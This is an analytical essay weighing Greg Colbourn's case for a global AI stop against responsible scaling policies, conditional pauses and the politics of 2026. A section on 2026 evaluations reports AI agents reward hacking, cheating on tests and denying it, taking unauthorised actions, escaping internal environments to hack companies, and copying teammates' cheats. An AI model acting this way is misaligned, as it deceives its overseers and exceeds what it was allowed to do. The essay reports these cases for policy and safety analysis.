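Halstead cited surveys in which AI researchers put the risk from rogue AI at 5%. Colbourn asked what mechanisms accounted for the other 95%. Halstead also cited a forecasting tournament called the XPT, in which professional forecasters gave AI a 0.03% chance of wiping out humanity by 2050 and a 0.38% chance by 2100. Domain experts in the tournament gave it 1.1% and 3%. Colbourn questioned the forecasters' qualifications and noted that the tournament, too, predated GPT-4.

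These numbers are now old, and the tournament's figures are not directly comparable with Colbourn's because they are not conditional on AGI being built. A forecaster who thinks AGI is a long way off will give a low number even if they think it would be very dangerous. This can't explain the whole gap, because the experts' 1.1% would be consistent with a 90% risk given AGI only if they had put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 1.2%.

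People who worked on the problem, or followed it closely, often gave much higher figures. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, told Colbourn he put the probability of doom at around 80%. Another commenter gave 75% if AGI arrives before 2035, and Colbourn cited Paul Christiano, a comparatively moderate alignment researcher, at about 50%. Colbourn's own 90% is therefore high even among worried people. The disagreement persists. In 2026, Kokotajlo and Erdil differed over how well vastly more numerous and capable AIs would treat people, and how much it matters that today's AIs are mostly "pretty nice".

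### How AI systems behaved in 2026

There is now some data on how well AI agents behave. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The company ran agents through 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and measured how often they cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives Gray Swan's figures for Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%), Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

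Differences this large suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating, more than you would expect from Colbourn's account of alignment research. But he wants near-perfection, and a cheating rate of 0.8% is not close to that. If the runs are independent, an agent with that rate has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs.

Cheating on a task is far from killing people. A quotation in the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, connects the two by describing low-stakes cheating as a sign of trouble at higher stakes. Anthropic research from August, summarised by InternetUA, gives this some support. Models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

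Other tests had similar results. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Stokel-Walker, reporting on another British evaluation in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, describes agents taking unauthorised actions online.

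Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also carried out real break-ins, getting onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacking into companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). The OpenAI agents, which had been communicating and collaborating, were trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. This fits Colbourn's view that the danger comes from indifference rather than malice. The incidents also resemble titotal's scenario of an early AI that goes too far and fails, since people found out and members of Congress demanded urgent action.

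Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads in groups, using 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. A third of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that AIs will keep one another in check because collusion is hard, since the bad behaviour spread by example and the agents didn't need to conspire.

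These results show that training still produces systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and roughly how often it does. No AI can overpower humanity yet, so the results can't show what one would do if it could. Good scores offer limited reassurance, since Colbourn always expected weak models to look fairly safe.

### Two bets on the end of the world

*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) gives the final terms of the bet. Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice. Ignoring interest and inflation, Colbourn breaks even if the chance of extinction is 50%, because he then has a 50% chance of having to repay €20,000. Grilo assumed that shares would return about 20% over the period, so the bet beats investing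 if his chance of getting paid is above 60%.

Several more commenters thought Colbourn would do better with an ordinary loan, since doubling the money in about three and a half years means paying roughly 21% a year on top of inflation. One critic estimated that he could borrow 10,000 and repay about 15,000 four years later. Colbourn said that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year, a rate that could rise. But his main motive was to show that he was serious. He had hoped to bet against someone who wanted to accelerate AI, rather than a fellow effective altruist.

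The bet is weaker evidence of Colbourn's beliefs than it looks. He thought that $10,000 for PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027, and he expected his investments to more than double if the world survived. Someone with those views could sensibly take the bet even if they thought the chance of extinction was much lower than 50%. One commenter disliked such bets because people who accept a financial loss for publicity make bets less useful as evidence of what anyone believes.

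In the same discussion, Colbourn described the world as "maybe 60% doomed". This is compatible with the 90% figure, which assumes that somebody builds AGI. Ignoring other causes of extinction, the two figures imply about a two-in-three chance that somebody does (0.67 × 0.9 = 0.6), an outcome Colbourn hoped to prevent. He gave no date for the 60%. His figure for the next five years was about 50%, and he said he had made "an exception on timelines" to secure the bet with Grilo.

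The economist Bryan Caplan made a smaller bet with Colbourn on terms that Yudkowsky had accepted in 2017. Caplan (2026) describes it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. He paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030, so the bet again breaks even at a 50% chance of the world ending by then. Caplan remarked that he had never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, which he thinks they obviously would do if they took their own view seriously. That doesn't follow for Colbourn, who thinks people can prevent doom and has spent heavily on trying.

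Neither bet tests the 90% figure. Colbourn loses if AGI is safe or arrives late, but he also loses if the world agrees to stop building it, which is the outcome he wants.

### What would settle the two premises

Colbourn's forecast in the first premise is wrong if no AI can match a top AI engineer by October 2028, even if one appears soon afterwards. The best sign that he was right would be a leading company that could dismiss its human engineers and researchers without slowing down. The months after that would show whether progress accelerates as sharply as he expects.

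The second premise is much harder to settle, because if Colbourn is right, the decisive evidence will come too late to use. A proof that people cannot control a superintelligence would greatly strengthen his case, as would a separate argument for each of his four problems that failure on that problem alone would kill everyone. The best evidence against him would be a training method that kept cheating and deception close to zero as models became more capable, together with tools for reading a model's internal workings well enough to tell whether its good behaviour was an act.

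## Would a global stop work better than the alternatives?

Colbourn's October post opens by claiming that people who argue against stopping or pausing AI either expect AGI to take a long time or think it is unlikely to end in doom. Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of doom at around 80% and took short timelines seriously, was a counterexample. He commented within a day that global stops and pauses seemed "basically unworkable" to him. He preferred to have governments enforce responsible scaling policies (RSPs).

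### How Hubinger would stop a company

Hubinger worked at Anthropic and had helped to draft its RSP, as he disclosed. His full plan, published by Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, relies on two kinds of test. A capability evaluation asks whether a model could do something dangerous, such as copying itself to other computers, if it tried. A safety evaluation asks whether it would try. He thought researchers could already measure capabilities reliably, but that nobody yet knew how to test a model's intentions. The plan goes like this:

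1. Companies promise to stop scaling when a model reaches a specified capability, and to resume only when they meet specified safety targets.
2. While models are too weak to take over, capability tests do most of the work. The policies say openly that nobody knows what test a more dangerous model should have to pass.
3. Governments turn the promises into law, which also binds companies that never promised anything.
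4. Researchers learn to understand a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception, and governments make that a condition of further scaling.
5. A company whose model might be able to take over must pass the test or stop. If it fails, it has a strong reason to move money and staff from scaling to the research that would let it pass.

A commenter called Akash asked what everyone else would do when one company's model reached the threshold for stopping. Hubinger thought that only that company would have to stop. Akash could accept this for a model that was good at hacking, but not for one that showed signs of deception or could build better AI while three to ten rivals were a few months behind. Hubinger replied that the leading company would have to show that it understood its model before continuing. If it couldn't, its rivals would catch up and have to stop at the same threshold,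 which would be safe if regulators had set the threshold correctly. If it could, it would stay ahead and continue to the next threshold, where it would have to prove more.

A threshold that nobody can pass would therefore stop the whole industry, one company at a time. Hubinger thought this was the best way to get a full stop. Colbourn said he could perhaps support this approach if RSPs were here to stay, but he thought AI had already passed the point where it should stop. So they disagreed less about the mechanism than about where to set the threshold and whether to trust the tests.

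David Krueger objected to Hubinger's claim about the tests, saying that people keep finding new ways to get more out of a model, and that a model connected to other software can do things it can't do alone. Hubinger admitted he had probably put the claim too strongly, and suggested that companies could keep their largest models mostly in-house. That suggestion is less reassuring now that OpenAI's agents have broken out of an internal test environment.

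Hubinger's plan also works only in countries that enforce it. If American law blocks the leading company and a Chinese rival catches up, the rival is blocked only if China enforces the same threshold. The plan can start without a treaty, which is an advantage, but by the time models are dangerous it needs much of the international agreement that he considered unrealistic for a global stop.

### What became of the promises

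Akash also objected that voluntary RSPs were not enough. Some companies would never adopt one, and competition would make it hard for any company to pause for more than a few months. Akash still preferred an immediate stop, but had more sympathy for RSPs if their supporters said plainly that governments should be able to order a halt. Hubinger said he did believe governments should have that power. He expected voluntary promises to lead to laws, because governments know what to do when 80% of an industry has committed to a standard and the rest are continuing without it.

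He was partly right. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks, which then served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But California's law, for example, requires reports on catastrophic risk rather than a test that a company must pass before it can continue.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The old policy had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since the admission could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund point out that the commitment had never been unconditional,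 because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones.

They decided it was better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely were harsher and thought Anthropic had broken its word.

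Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still promises delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will wait until it matches them. In both situations, waiting would put Anthropic at little competitive disadvantage. In other situations, including the close race with careless rivals that worried Akash, it says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing.

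This could matter soon. A model can count as highly capable if AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic comes close to that description.

### Waiting for clearer evidence

An RSP with legal force is a kind of conditional pause, and there are good general reasons to prefer one to an immediate stop. Researchers can study more powerful systems before the pause begins. People become more willing to pause as the evidence of danger gets clearer, so a later pause might last longer. A conditional pause is also easier to agree to, because nobody has to stop anything they are already doing, and few people object to the principle that nobody should build a very dangerous AI. One supporter of conditional pauses in the September 2023 debate thought a permanent worldwide ban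 might well be the best outcome, but set it aside as unrealistic.

Colbourn objected to a conditional pause because nobody could count on noticing the danger in time. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face and Modal Labs in July 2026, Sam Altman said that the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This supports a conditional pause in that clear evidence did lead a company to stop training. It also supports Colbourn's objection, because the evidence was a real break-in, which a conditional pause is supposed to prevent.

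### Evasion, overhang and tyranny

Some people opposed any pause. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that a global pause was very unlikely and would be harmful if it happened. A realistic pause would cover only some countries. Researchers who cared least about safety would move abroad or rent computers there, and companies at home would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. Alignment research would suffer too, because it depends on trying ideas on real systems and correcting mistakes. Belrose described the years before GPT-3 as an accidental pause, in which researchers produced a lot of theory that turned out to be of little use.

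The pause would probably not cover hardware. If chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the same money would buy 16 times as much performance after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Lifting the pause could then cause the sudden jump in AI capabilities that both sides fear.

David Manheim called this a straw man. He said that he and others had proposed national rules as a step towards an international regime, and that nobody wanted to pause briefly in a few countries and then remove every limit. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap doesn't guarantee that anything will follow it, which is a fair reply to Manheim and also applies to Colbourn. Colbourn wanted to control hardware and raise the limits slowly, which would deal with most of the overhang, but every added control makes the agreement harder to reach.

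Matthew Barnett thought a ban would become harder to maintain over time. He compared a country that broke it to a tax haven, but with far more to gain. Even if a ban on chip production made computing eleven times as expensive, he argued, ordinary hardware progress could bring the price back down within about a decade. Algorithms improve even faster. At Colbourn's own rate of 2.5-fold a year, a training run just under a fixed compute limit could achieve after five years what would have taken nearly 100 times as much compute at the start (2.5^5). This progress would presumably slow if nobody could train large models, but much of it comes from small experiments and published ideas. Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state.

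Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40% if the world enforced a pause, but this was a rough guess. Manheim reasonably replied that treaties have mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a world government. Colbourn saw the fear of dictatorship as another reason to shut AI down, since AI could centralise power by itself. Barnett agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state, and would have accepted a police state to prevent a catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but he didn't think the evidence was strong enough. So Colbourn's opening claim is wrong about Hubinger but largely right about Barnett.

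### A taboo on something profitable

Colbourn hoped that a taboo would remove much of the need to police a moratorium, as it has with human cloning. Robi Rahman thought the comparison was "totally wrong". He argued that there is no black market in clones because hardly anybody would gain from having one, but that if companies stopped developing AI for 40 years while hardware kept improving, anyone could get rich by training an AGI on a gaming laptop. He compared enforcement to seizing drugs in a world where everyone with a phone is an addict.

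Colbourn replied that nobody can get rich from AGI, because they would lose control of it first. This would deter only people who already agree with him, and the people most likely to break a ban don't. His better answer to the laptop objection is that his stop would also restrict hardware. But Rahman is right about the incentives, and cloning is weak evidence that a taboo could overcome them.

Gerald Monroe, a commenter on Belrose's essay, offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a very powerful, profitable or military technology that the world had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim suggested human cloning and CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, though he admitted neither was quite what Monroe meant. Industry could switch from CFCs to a more expensive substitute, but AGI has no obvious substitute. Monroe also pointed out that the great powers limited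 their nuclear weapons only after building enormous arsenals. A global stop would require them to give up AGI before anyone has it.

Chris Leong doubted that a taboo could form in time. Colbourn's answer was to regulate the big laboratories first, which is sound as long as training remains so expensive. Another reader thought the taboo already existed outside the technology industry. In a September 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 76% agreed that preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities should be an important goal of policy, and 12% disagreed. That is strong support for a policy, but it isn't a taboo, because people can give that answer and still work for an AI company.

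Leong suggested the more modest step of getting people to agree that in an ideal world they would pause AI where it was. This could make a real pause easier to discuss later.

### Steering instead of slowing

A commenter on "AGI rising" worried about futures worse than extinction, in which enormous numbers of beings suffer. The commenter thought campaigners' limited time and money might do more good if spent on making AI development less dangerous rather than on slowing it down. Developers could, for example, build in fail-safes so that a system that goes wrong doesn't do so in the worst possible way. Cooperating with the companies might get such measures adopted, whereas a loud campaign for a pause might provoke a backlash.

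Colbourn thought futures of this kind were unlikely, and that it was too late to steer because alignment research would need to be ten years ahead of where it was. He also said it would be very hard to persuade people to sacrifice themselves and the whole world to avoid a fate worse than death. The commenter had not proposed such a sacrifice. Their point was about where the next hour or dollar does the most good, and Colbourn never showed that a campaign for a stop was the best use of either. Fail-safes would be useful whether or not the campaign succeeds, so it seems reasonable for some people to work on them.

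### Who pays for waiting

A reader called riceissa agreed with Colbourn about timelines and doom but thought campaigners were not being honest with the public. Colbourn had written that "we" could still have all the nice things without AGI, only a bit later. Riceissa objected that the people who would have to wait are alive now, while the people who enjoy the results might live millions of years in the future. According to riceissa, people today can roughly choose either a 10% chance of utopia in their lifetimes and a 90% chance of extinction, or near-certain death followed by a probable utopia for their descendants. Riceissa would choose the second option but suspected that many people would prefer the first.

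Colbourn proposed a third option, a pause of a few years or a decade to give researchers time to catch up on alignment. He also called ageing "basically already a solved problem", or one that scientists would solve within a decade or so. His view of ageing is extremely optimistic, and a stop with no end date could last longer than ten years.

His case doesn't depend on the optimism if doom is as likely as he thinks. Suppose a safe AGI would immediately end death from disease and old age, and a ten-year pause means 600 million people die before it arrives (about 60 million a year). Going ahead with a 90% risk would save, on average, 800 million of today's eight billion people. After the pause, 7.4 billion of them would be left, so building AGI then would save at least as many if the risk had fallen to 89%. A decade of safety research would only have to reduce the risk by one percentage point.

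The result changes at lower risks. If the risk is 10% today, the pause has to bring it below 3% to be worthwhile. If it is 1%, a ten-year pause would lead to more deaths among people now alive than it could prevent. Colbourn said the trade was easily worth making even at 1 to 10%, but on these assumptions that is wrong at 1%.

John Halstead suggested that Colbourn rest his case on a 1% risk, while giving his personal estimate of over 50% and adding that a range of estimates made more than 1% plausible. Isaac Dunn agreed, because he found Colbourn overconfident rather than alarmist. A 1% chance of extinction is enough to justify strict regulation, and it may justify a long stop for anyone who gives great weight to future generations. But the lower the risk, the less harm a stop can do before it outweighs the benefit. If Belrose were right that a stop carries a 30% chance of tyranny, and tyranny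 were only a tenth as bad as extinction, the stop would be as bad as a 3% risk of extinction. That is worse than a 1% risk but much better than a 90% one. So Colbourn was right not to rest the case for a global stop on 1%, even if his own number put readers off.

### The politics of slowing down in 2026

In 2023 the companies treated a pause as something other people wanted. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). It asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted the ability to slow down if it became necessary,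 but they were not asking to slow down yet, so their statement is much closer to Leong's pause in theory than to Colbourn's stop.

OpenAI supported the idea in similar terms, saying that AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would need to control its pace. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argued for preparing early, because otherwise governments would be unable to coordinate or would have to use much worse methods.

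In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged companies to slow down. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him, while policymakers had mixed reactions. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This is close to what Hubinger wanted in 2023. Amodei opposes a general pause and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because he thinks the risk depends on how people build AI. Colbourn could reply that 90 days is little time to solve a problem for which he wanted at least five years.

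In December, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on developing advanced models and building data centres (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). She also wants to stop selling chips to China. That might prevent China from taking the lead during an American pause, but it does not give China a reason to join the pause.

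The hardest part of Colbourn's plan is getting China to agree. He wanted the backing of the UN Security Council, where both China and the United States have a veto. AI was high on the agenda when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw both a shared danger and competition between the two countries. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it set common warning signs and brakes that each side could enforce. That is more promising than a taboo because it assumes both countries will be tempted to cheat.

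### Would 2023 have been too early?

If the world had stopped at GPT-4 in 2023, it would have given up more than three years of progress to avoid models that have not so far caused a catastrophe. Researchers would also have missed the cheating and break-ins of 2026, from which they have learned things they could not have learned from GPT-4. On this point, supporters of a conditional pause have the stronger argument. Their prediction that people would become more willing to slow down as the evidence improved has also held up well.

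Colbourn can answer that nobody knew in 2023 that the next few generations of AI would be survivable, and that stopping too early does far less damage than stopping too late. A treaty would also take time to negotiate. Nuclear arms treaties between only two countries have taken three or four years. If serious talks on AI began now and took as long, they would produce a treaty in 2029 or 2030, after Colbourn's deadline for AGI. So although 2023 was probably too early to stop, it was a good time to start negotiating.

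### What would settle the dispute

The most useful test would be for the United States and China to let inspectors monitor some of their largest computing clusters, to see whether the inspectors could detect a large training run that someone was trying to hide. If they could, Belrose's case against a global stop would be much weaker. But if small groups kept matching the previous year's best models with a fraction of the computing power, even good inspections would soon be inadequate, and Barnett's fears about enforcement would look justified.

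Hubinger's alternative, enforced scaling policies, faces a simpler test. At some point a leading company will have a model that it cannot show to be safe, with a rival close behind. The policies can do most of what Colbourn wanted from a moratorium if a government makes both companies stop at the same threshold, but not if the government lets the first one continue because its rival is in another country.
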